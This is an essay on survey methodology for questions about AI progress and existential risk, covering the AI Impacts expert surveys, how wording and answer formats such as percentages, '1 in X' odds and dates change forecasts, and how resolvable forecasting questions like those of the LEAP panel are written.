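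AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about full automation in two ways. Some researchers forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, again by machines that do it better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider whether automation would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

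AI Impacts then combined the individual answers into a single forecast for each event. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for every task reached 50% in 2047, and the forecast for every occupation reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later.

Taken literally, this makes no sense. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the predicted date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The gap looks like the same mistake as in the Polish invasion example, but with dates instead of probabilities.

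The result also held in the latest edition. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the figures.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap | Wait for occupations ÷ wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
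| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has nearly halved, which might suggest that researchers are becoming more consistent. The last column suggests otherwise. Counting from the year of each survey, they expected to wait about four times as long for occupations as for tasks, every time. Both waits got shorter and the disagreement between them stayed about the same size in proportion. (In 2016 the waits were 45 and roughly 120 years, a ratio of 2.7, so the proportion hasn't always been four.)

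Researchers may think of tasks and occupations as different events, in which case the gap is not purely a framing effect. A "task" may suggest a short piece of desk work that a computer can finish, like translating a page, while an occupation like nursing also involves lifting patients, calming relatives and taking the blame when something goes wrong. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* considers explanations of this kind, including the possibility that respondents thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or took automation to mean that employers would actually adopt it. If so, a later date for occupations makes sense, but the respondents had set aside the definition, which covered every task and told them to ignore adoption.

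Another problem with blaming the definitions is that AI Impacts changed other things too. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who expects a great war this century could leave it out of the forecast about tasks and include it in the one about occupations. Researchers also had to forecast the automation of particular occupations, including their own, before the question about all occupations. People who have just thought about the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date.

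The 69-year gap therefore reflects the combined effect of the definition, the instruction and the earlier questions, not just the swap of "tasks" for "occupations", and no one has measured how much each contributes. AI Impacts could separate these effects by giving every version the same instruction, asking about the particular occupations first for a random half of respondents, and telling a separately drawn random half that an occupation is automatable once machines can do all its tasks. If the gap remained, it would be very hard to justify as a difference between the two events.

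Anyone who quotes 2047 as "when experts expect full automation" has picked the earlier of two answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests pooling both questions, which gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The pooled forecast represents the uncertainty better, but it averages two questions that may be about different things.

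### Three wordings of extinction

Each researcher also answered one of three questions about the worst outcome, again chosen at random. The general version asked for the chance that further progress in AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this version, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 language models the same question.

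| What researchers gave a probability for | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| *Human inability to control* future advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it *within the next 100 years* | 5% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics by its lead researcher Katja Grace, treats these results as a sign that the estimate is robust. The median researcher put the chance at 5% or more however AI Impacts worded the question. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the number came from one unlucky phrase.

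But in the first two rows, the question about losing control of AI got an answer twice as high as the general question about extinction from AI. The general question should get the higher answer, because it also covers other ways AI could cause extinction, such as the terrorist's virus. This is the same violation as with the flood, here in a sample of AI experts, and the question that names a cause got the higher number.

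The doubling of the median may exaggerate the difference. People who answer in percentages tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. Still, the difference is the opposite of what consistent beliefs would produce, as Tversky and Kahneman would have predicted.

It also weakens an inference in the FAQ. AI Impacts argues that if researchers see a 5% chance within a hundred years, they presumably see at least a 5% chance for all time. That is logically correct, but Tversky and Kahneman warn that it is unsafe to assume people's answers will respect such limits, and the question about control shows that these researchers' answers don't always do so.

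In the 2024 edition, the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Some of the rise may be real, but a headline saying that AI researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled would be too strong, even though the median did double. Across all three wordings, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more, so the median might not have moved at all if just a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead. The sample also changed, as the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

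Whether the question mentions the event also makes a large difference, so someone can make researchers look calm or alarmed by choosing which question to ask. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. It points out that the two results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation from day to day.

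### Criticism of the researcher surveys

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several AI researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people who already expect doom, and that some made respondents assume machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey emphasised extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

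Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should find out. She also said she had written what she called a well-regarded case against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

Her later FAQ gives more detail about the survey. AI Impacts invited people to a survey on "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk. It tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they interpreted them. Half the respondents rated everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5% as everyone else.

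That last result is strong evidence that the number didn't come from worried researchers being more likely to take part. It doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint, because people who had hardly thought about the subject read the same questions as everyone else and are probably the easiest to influence. His point about assumptions holds for the questions that assume such machines will exist, but the three extinction questions don't assume that.

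Van Erven is right that the numbers are hard to interpret when nobody knows what the respondents had in mind. But if he means that vagueness exaggerated the risk, the evidence is against him, because the wording that named a mechanism, human inability to control AI, got the highest median. A survey that listed detailed mechanisms would probably have alarmed its readers more. A better test of bias would be to give a random half of the researchers a list of ways advanced AI could turn out safe, and see how far the 5% falls.

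### Changes that made no difference

Some changes of wording have little effect. Zhang and Dafoe's survey asked a random third of respondents whether they agreed that "AI" should be carefully managed, and asked the rest the same question about "robots" or "AI and robots". GovAI reports no significant difference between the three versions (p = 0.146, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in seven). On a scale from −2 to 2, agreement was 0.09 lower for "robots" than for "AI", and 0.03 lower for "AI and robots".

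The choice of term changed which products these same people thought of, so apparently they pictured different machines and wanted all of them managed carefully. The statement is also very easy to agree with. In the whole sample, 82% agreed and only 6% disagreed, which left little room for the term to make a difference. The experiment also did not ask anyone how likely anything was, so the result does not guarantee that "robot takeover" and "AI takeover" would get the same answers.

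Adding a time frame can also make little difference. In another experiment, Zhang and Dafoe asked people whether AI and automation would create more jobs than they eliminate, with a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years or with none, and again found no significant difference in the answers. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5% with or without the hundred-year limit. Perhaps they expect that if AI destroys humanity it will do so this century, but some respondents probably just skim past the date. YouGov did get very different answers about extinction when it asked about the next decade rather than the next millennium, so a pollster can't assume that people will either ignore a deadline or notice it.

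### What precision costs

Precise questions also have problems, and the first is length. Respondents who are paid a small reward to finish a survey have an incentive to skim a long definition. Zhang and Dafoe's definition of high-level machine intelligence ran to 65 words. It covered "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today", compared machines with "the median human", gave the common-sense questions that travel agents ask as an example, and made an exception for jury service.

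The jargon is a problem even for people who read every word. Someone who isn't sure what a median human is can answer an easier question instead, such as "Will computers soon be very clever?" Psychologists call this attribute substitution, and Kahneman's *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice* treats it as a central feature of intuitive judgment. People typically don't notice that they are doing it, and the pollster can't tell from their answers that theyducked the original question.

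Something like this seems to have happened. GovAI reports that the median American in 2018 gave a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028. The public's forecast reached 50% in 2026, using the method AI Impacts had applied to researchers, whose forecast reached 50% in 2061. The researchers had a stricter definition, which required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks.

GovAI doubts that the definitions explain the gap, partly because the gap is so large. That argument is weakened by AI Impacts' finding of a 69-year gap among researchers who were given two definitions that seem to mean the same thing. GovAI also says that an earlier pilot survey got similar answers from the public with the researchers' definition. But the pilot definition it prints describes computers with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is a much easier standard to meet. So nobody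 has yet shown how the public would answer with the researchers' stricter definition.

Substitution is only one possible explanation for the public's early date, and one result counts against it. If the jargon had confused ordinary readers, people with degrees in computer science or engineering should have answered more like the researchers. But their median for 2028 was 50%, hardly different from everyone else's, though there were only 195 of them. Perhaps the public really was more optimistic about the technology than the people building it.

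A vivid label can also obscure a careful definition. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes "humanity's downfall". Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* gives the definition as advanced AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. This is fairly precise, but everyone may survive a loss of control. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. A reader who sees only "downfall" will assume that they expect everybody to die, when their answers might be mostly about losing control. The only way to find out is to ask for the two probabilities separately.

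For a survey of the general public, the best compromise is probably one short sentence in ordinary words, with the date at the front, where people will see it. "By the end of 2035, will AI systems have taken control of most people's phones, so that nobody can get it back?" leaves a lot undefined, but most people can understand it in one reading. The pollster can put the full definition behind a link and ask afterwards whether an obvious borderline case, such as a lockout that lasts a week, would count. The pollster can then count the people who say yes, who have answered a different question from the one intended.

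It is better to do this testing before the first wave of a survey. When Zhang and colleagues followed up the 2016 researcher survey in 2019, they reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. This made much of their data hard to compare with the rest of the series, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts has kept its own wording almost unchanged, so it can follow opinion over time, but the puzzle about tasks and occupations remains. A pollster who finds a fault in an established question can fix it and still continue the series by giving the old wording to a random half of the sample and the new wording to the other half. Answers to the old wording can be compared with earlier waves, and the difference between the halves shows the effect of the change.

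## Choosing the answer scale: worry, likelihood, percentages, odds and dates

After settling the wording, a pollster has to choose the form of the answers, and this choice can change the results enough to support opposite headlines about the same event. Respondents asked about AI systems taking control of most people's phones by the end of 2035 could say how worried they are, pick a phrase such as "somewhat likely", type a percentage, complete the words "1 in ...", or name a year.

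### Degrees of worry

Nearly everyone can answer on a concern scale without doing arithmetic, and a pollster who repeats the question unchanged can see whether worry is rising.

But worry is a poor guide to how likely people think an event is, as the answers about an act of God showed. In the same YouGov poll, AI ranked fifth of the nine causes of extinction by concern but seventh by likelihood, below an asteroid.

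### Words for likelihood

Phrases such as "very likely" and "not very likely" at least measure expectation, and people use them every day, but they don't mean the same thing to everyone. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell a story about the American general David Gray, who helped assess the plan to invade Cuba in 1961. He wrote that it had a "fair chance". He meant that the odds were not too good, but President Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. Two respondents who tick "somewhat likely" may also mean very different things by it, and the results won't show the difference.

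Short lists of answers also lose information. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which has an interest in forecasting mass killings, summarises research led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers on geopolitical forecasters. When the researchers sorted the forecasters' numerical estimates into a few broad categories, the estimates became less accurate at every level of skill, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Those forecasters were trying hard to predict political events, whereas someone who has never thought about AI takeover may not have a belief precise enough to lose detail in a short list.

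The loss is worst at the bottom of the scale. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years, 66% chose the lowest option, "not at all likely". That group could include people who think extinction is impossible and people who would put the chance at 1 in 200 if pressed.

A pollster can add more options at the low end, but the spacing of a list can also influence the answers. Here are two possible lists for the same question:

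| Position | Evenly spaced | Spaced for rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0–20% | Less than 1 in a million |
| Second | 20–40% | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Middle | 40–60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Fourth | 60–80% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Highest | 80–100% | More than 1 in 10 |

Someone without a firm view may choose the middle option because it looks like the ordinary answer, and that option is about 50% on the first list but less than 1% on the second. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues found this effect in the 1980s when they asked Germans how much television they watched. About 16% reported more than two and a half hours a day when the list mostly offered shorter times, and about 38% did when it mostly offered longer ones. People know far more about their own viewing than about the future of AI, so the list can probably influence their answers about takeover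 more.

The order of the options can matter too. People who read a list tend to favour the options near the top, while people who hear one over the phone tend to favour the last ones. Reversing the order for a random half of the sample balances this effect and lets the pollster measure it, though it doesn't remove the effect from individual answers.

### Percentages

A percentage avoids the ambiguity of words like "likely", because 20% is the same number for everyone. The pollster can also compare it with other forecasts and, if the event has a deadline, check it against what happened.

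Ordinary people understand percentages in weather forecasts reasonably well. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues in which whether the forecast suited the decision people had to make mattered much more than whether it was given as a probability or a frequency (such as 1 in 10). In a later experiment, contrary to earlier research, people understood the probability better than the frequency. But these people were reading a forecast, which is easier than producing one, and the chance of rain is usually far higher than one in a million.

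Some people misunderstand percentages. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a survey about the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years. Its analysis covers the 395 people left after excluding everyone who typed a number above 100 when asked for a percentage. Any respondents who were equally confused but typed a lower number, such as 80, were still included.

Very small chances cause more trouble. A person who thinks that an event has a 0.1% chance can easily overshoot by five points but can't undershoot by more than a tenth of a point, so careless answers are mostly too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) discusses a common way to correct distorted estimates, the linear log odds method. It takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by a slope γ and adds a constant τ:

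$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \gamma \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \tau$$

Here *p* is the answer someone gave and *p*′ is the corrected one. With a slope of 2 and a constant of 0, an answer of 5% becomes about 0.28%, or 1 in 362. Researchers normally set the slope by comparing past forecasts with what happened. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so nobody knows how to correct the public's answers about it.

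### When 50% means "no idea"

The psychologists Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff pointed out another problem with percentages. In everyday English, "fifty-fifty" often means "who knows?", so some people may type 50 without believing that the event is as likely as not. The data then contain many answers at exactly 50 and hardly any at 45 or 55.

People who answer 50% because they have no idea can change the results a good deal. Suppose that 100 people estimate the chance that AI will take over phones. Forty say 2%, fifteen say 5%, fifteen say 20%, and thirty say 50% because they have no idea. The median is 5% and the mean is 19.6%. Without those thirty answers, the median is 2% and the mean is 6.5%.

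The pollster can offer "I have no idea" next to the box, and ask anyone who still types 50 whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure. This is better than deleting every 50, because some people mean it.

A different problem is that an *average* near 50% can hide disagreement. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public whether people would be able to tell if an AI system had experiences of its own. The mean answers were 55% and 57%, and the researchers concluded that both groups were unsure because these were close to 50%. But the standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied, were 31 and 28 points, close to the 29 or so that would result if answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Many individuals must therefore have been far from 50%, and the groups may have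 been divided more than unsure.

Paying people for accuracy can also produce extra answers of 50%. The quadratic scoring rule, a common way to pay, deducts the square of the error from a full prize of 1. Someone who says 20% gets 0.96 if the event doesn't happen and 0.36 if it does, while someone who says 50% gets 0.75 either way. On average, a person who believes 20% earns more by saying so, but Offerman and Palley show in *Lossed in translation* that people who especially dislike losses may prefer the guaranteed 0.75. Most opinion polls don't pay for accuracy, so this matters mainly for forecasting studies.

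### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Odds of 1 in X let people write very small chances without a string of zeros. To give a chance of 1 in 15 million as a percentage, a respondent would have to type 0.0000067.

The best-known test of this format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In its 2022 tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, and it calls this its public survey. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, notes that the graduates came largely from the United Kingdom and the United States, where most adults don't have a degree.

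The institute first asked for percentages. It then went back to the same group and gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). After that, it asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". These are the median answers:

| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X | Difference |
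|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The first factor is 15,000,000 ÷ 20 = 750,000. The 5% covers nuclear war, disease, asteroids and everything else, although people sometimes quote this result as if it were about AI.

In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a 1 in 15 million chance is an expected loss of about 530. The first would justify an enormous effort to prevent extinction. The second looks more like a modest road safety problem, at least if we ignore future generations.

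By comparison, argument had little effect on the tournament's forecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%. This was one of the larger changes, and Karger was wary of attributing it to persuasion.

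### Why the answers moved so far

In the follow-up, the institute switched from percentages to odds, added the examples, and repeated a question people had already answered, which may have suggested that it wanted a different answer. So the factor of 750,000 is not the effect of the new format alone, although people often describe it that way.

Asking for percentages probably raised the first answers. People see percentages in election forecasts and exam results, where most numbers fall between 5 and 95, and 1% can feel like the smallest reasonable answer. Karger mentions that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%. But respondents weren't limited to whole numbers. The median percentage in the public survey for extinction by AI by 2030 was 0.001%, so at least some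 of them typed decimals.

The examples probably pulled the second answers down. Their median, 1 in 15 million, is close to the 1 in 10 million given in the example of the future president. When the institute later repeated the exercise without its rarest examples, several people picked the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything listed, which ranks it against other events but doesn't give its probability.

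Examples can also raise people's answers. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. He put the true figure for stings at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's response, but researchers could use the same approach to find out which format works best, by testing people on rare events with known frequencies.

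People can misread odds given as "1 in X". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages for chances below 1%, but it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, because some readers take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500. If respondents make the same mistake, a frightened person might write 1 in 10 million because 10 million is a big number. Asking "how many chances in 10 million?" would prevent this by fixing the denominator. The "1 in X" format also cannot express zero, so the pollster has to add a box for "impossible".

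Karger thinks that many people can't tell very small chances apart, and that someone who says 2% may not distinguish it from 1 in 300,000. This seems the most plausible explanation for why a change of format and a few examples could have such a large effect. It also fits the fact that the ratio between the medians hardly changed, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but little idea of how likely any of them is.

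It is therefore a mistake to treat 1 in 15 million as the public's real belief and the 5% as an illusion. Karger concluded that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He believed that examples from across the whole range would help people on balance, but said this still needed testing.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought that experts probably wouldn't change their answers as much, because most of them already had considered views, and that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is reasonable, but a smaller effect could still be very large. If the new format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% for extinction by AI would become about 1 in 33,000. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the format on experts.

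In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute listed five topics for future tournaments, including better ways of asking about low probabilities. By the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment with the institute on this problem. Early results suggested that some formats produced more accurate forecasts than others, but the data came from only a few hundred people, and Karger didn't know whether the finding would hold.

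A survey experiment with four groups could separate the explanations for the original result. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as 1 in X. One group in each pair would first see the examples, written in the format it answers in (such as 0.0003% for lightning). If the examples explained most of the original result, the two groups that saw them would give similar answers.

### Dates

Pollsters can ask about time in two ways. In a fixed-date question, they name a year and ask for the probability that the event will have happened by then. In a fixed-probability question, they name a probability, such as 50%, and ask for the year when the event's probability will reach that level. If people had consistent beliefs, both questions would give the same curve of probability over time.

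Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues tried both in May 2024 on 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Their subject was when an AI system will have subjective experience, such as feeling pleasure or pain, which has nothing to do with takeover. It is a useful comparison anyway, because it is another unfamiliar event that people can't look up. Each respondent got one of the two formats. The median answers were:

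| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists already | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year when the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

The public's answers conflict between the two formats. The median chance is only 60% in 2100 in one format but reaches 90% by 2075 in the other, and a journalist could honestly report either figure.

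Most of the trouble may come from people who think AI systems will never have subjective experience, because the fixed-probability question had no "never" option. A separate question asked for the chance of "never", and the public's median answer was 25%. So at least half the public put the chance of it ever happening at 75% or less, and they could not truthfully name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the missing option may have made the dates earlier and less reliable.

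When a curve was fitted to each person's three answers, the median dates did not differ significantly between the formats. That doesn't prove that the formats are interchangeable, especially at the extremes, where a question about takeover is likely to fall.

Means are even less useful for dates than for percentages. The public's mean year for a 90% chance was 2282, two centuries after the median.

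A third approach is to ask when something will happen, without mentioning probability. When the institute asked this about human extinction in its survey of graduates, the median answer was the year 2500. It also asked how many people will be born from 2023 onwards, and the median answer was 9 billion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the world would reach that number around 2092. Birth rates may fall, but Williams cites a projection in which at least 10 billion more people are born before 2200 even at very low fertility. So the second answer implies that humanity will end, or at least stop having children, centuries before the year given in the first.

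The institute didn't ask for reasons. One reader guessed, in a comment on the article, that people had imagined an extinction scenario and named the year it happened, without thinking about how likely it was. If so, asking only "when?" mostly measures when people imagine the scenario happening.

### Asking in two formats

No single format is reliable enough for rare events, so a pollster who wants to know how likely people think an AI takeover is should use two. Percentages and 1 in X are a good pair, because they seem to err in opposite directions. For the question about phones, the procedure could be:

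1. Write one description of the event, with a date, and use it word for word in both versions.
2. Assign each respondent at random to one format. Don't ask everybody both, because people may adjust their second answer to match their first.
3. Allow decimals in the percentage version, and offer "impossible" and "no idea" in both.
4. Leave out examples of rare events, or show them to a random half of each group so that their effect can be measured.
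5. Convert all the answers to the same unit, then publish both medians and the full distribution.

When people give their answers as "1 in X", the pollster should not average the X's. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in a million, the average X is about 500,000, but the average chance is about 1 in 20.

Suppose that the results, leaving out people who said they had no idea, look like this (the numbers are invented):

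| Chance of an AI takeover of phones by the end of 2035 | Percentage group | 1-in-X group |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 12% | 10% |
| Less than 1 in a million | 1% | 24% |
| 1 in a million to just under 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | 5% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | 31% | 15% |
| 1 in 10 to just under 1 in 2 | 21% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 in 2 | 17% | 5% |
| More than 1 in 2 | 10% | 3% |
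| **Median answer** | **8%** | **1 in 5,000** |

The medians differ by a factor of 400, so the pollster could not report either one alone as the public's estimate. The pollster could report that at least about a sixth of respondents gave a takeover of phones a chance of 1 in 10 or more, whichever way the question was asked. The share was 48% in the percentage group and 17% in the other group. Some of the people who answered exactly 1 in 2 may have had no idea, and subtracting everyone who gave that answer would lower the shares to 31% and 12% of all respondents.

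## Writing a forecasting question that can be settled

The pollster in the last example could report how likely people thought an AI takeover of phones was by the end of 2035, but in 2036 nobody could say which of them had been right. The question doesn't define a takeover precisely enough for two people to agree on whether one has happened. That is fine for an opinion poll, which measures what people think now. If the pollster also wants to find out whose expectations were accurate, the question needs a definite answer that someone can look up.

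### A date, criteria, a source and a rule for unclear cases

A forecasting question needs a deadline, resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide the answer), a source that supplies the facts, and a rule for cases the source leaves unclear. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, print the full text of questions that the Forecasting Research Institute put to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel is known as LEAP. One question was about the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving vehicles will provide in 2027 and 2030:

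- The deadlines are 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2031, and later data don't count.
- A vehicle counts only if it needs no human intervention while it is driving itself.
- The main source is the financial reports of the larger ride-hailing companies.
- If there are no credible reports, the institute decides with the help of at least three industry experts from outside the panel.

Respondents also saw a starting point. The institute estimated that self-driving vehicles provided 36,000 of 13.6 million daily trips, or 0.265%.

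Vaguer words need more elaborate rules. Another question was whether AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. For the answer to be yes, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, has to report that someone has found a solution. The assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If there is no credible report, the answer is no, so a company can't settle the question by announcing a proof.

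Forecasters can interpret even a carefully drafted question in opposite ways. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because this had happened.

Members of the public can also make forecasts on websites such as Metaculus, where they enter probabilities or dates, and Manifold, where they bet play money and the person who wrote a question usually settles it. On either site, better drafting can't fix a question about human extinction, because if AI kills everyone, nobody will be there to settle the question or collect any winnings. Forecasters can therefore be rewarded only for saying no, so a low forecast on such a question is weak evidence that the danger is low.

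### Three scenarios for 2030

Murphy and colleagues also wanted a forecast of AI progress in general, which no single statistic measures. They wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030, each more than a hundred words long. These are some of the details:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
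| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | No car can drive itself everywhere | Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |
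| Home robots | Make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing |

An ability counts if some AI system has it reliably and the computing costs no more than a professional's salary for the same time. The ability counts even if nobody uses it.

The institute asked people what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching" the general level of AI progress, rather than how likely each scenario was. The institute will put that choice to the panel in December 2030, and the votes will settle the question. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

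### Does the slow scenario assume too much?

The institute released the report on 10 November 2025. Four days later, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that even the slow scenario described something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a person can. Respondents could not choose a future in which AI stagnated or improved only modestly. Bouchard thought this could produce an anchoring effect, in which people judge what is plausible by the options they are given.

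Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, replied that the words "best matching" solved this problem, because if progress falls short of the slow scenario, that scenario is still the closest of the three. He also thought most of the abilities it describes were close to what AI could already do in 2025. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, made a similar defence and added that some people believed the slow scenario had already come true. He said the question wasn't meant to cover futures beyond either end of the range, and that a longer list of scenarios would have tired respondents and made their answers worse. But he agreed that the report should have included the words "best matching" with the results.

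Bouchard accepted that people would understand the phrase, but she didn't accept that it removed the anchoring effect. She later cited a Metaculus question about when a reliable and general household robot will be developed, which had a median forecast of mid-2032. She considers Metaculus users optimistic about AI, so if even they expected such a robot only after 2030, the slow scenario seemed too fast to be the lowest option.

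Differences in the event and the forecasters could explain the gap without any effect of wording. According to Bouchard, the Metaculus question has many requirements that the slow scenario lacks, and the scenario allows for a slow robot that sometimes needs help. A more demanding event should come later. The forecasters were also different people, and a median of mid-2032 is compatible with a substantial chance of success by 2030.

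Tereick and Murphy are right about the logic of the question, because the slow scenario is still the best match for any future with less progress than it describes. But the list of scenarios can still influence people's answers, as the list of viewing times influenced how much television Germans reported watching. The institute could test this by adding a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025, for a random half of respondents. If people were using "best matching" as intended, the new option should take votes almost entirely from the slow scenario. If the predicted votes for the rapid scenario also fell, the original list had probably raised them.

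In a comment on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, Bouchard put the chance of all the slow scenario's abilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. The software part already looks much more likely than that. By May 2026, the best model on one well-known test succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. That test doesn't cover household robots, where her doubts seem more reasonable.

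### A vote share reported as a probability

Separately, the institute initially misreported the 23% as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, when respondents had predicted a share of votes.

In an election forecast, a candidate's expected share of the vote is different from the probability that the candidate wins. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) considers a candidate who is forecast to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points. The candidate loses only if the result is more than one standard error below the forecast, so assuming a normal distribution, the chance of winning is about 84%. According to *Projecting Confidence* (2021), voters judge how close a race is differently when they see a probability of winning instead of a vote share.

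The scenarios add another complication, because panelists in 2030 may disagree about what has happened. Let *r* be someone's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share who will choose it if progress isn't. The vote share this person should expect, on average, is

$$v = r \times a + (1-r) \times b$$

titotal uses 23%, 90% and 20% in a similar calculation. With those percentages, this calculation gives 0.207 + 0.154, or about 36%. The person believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance but should predict that about 36% of panelists will choose it. The two numbers agree if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right, or if its mistakes cancel out.

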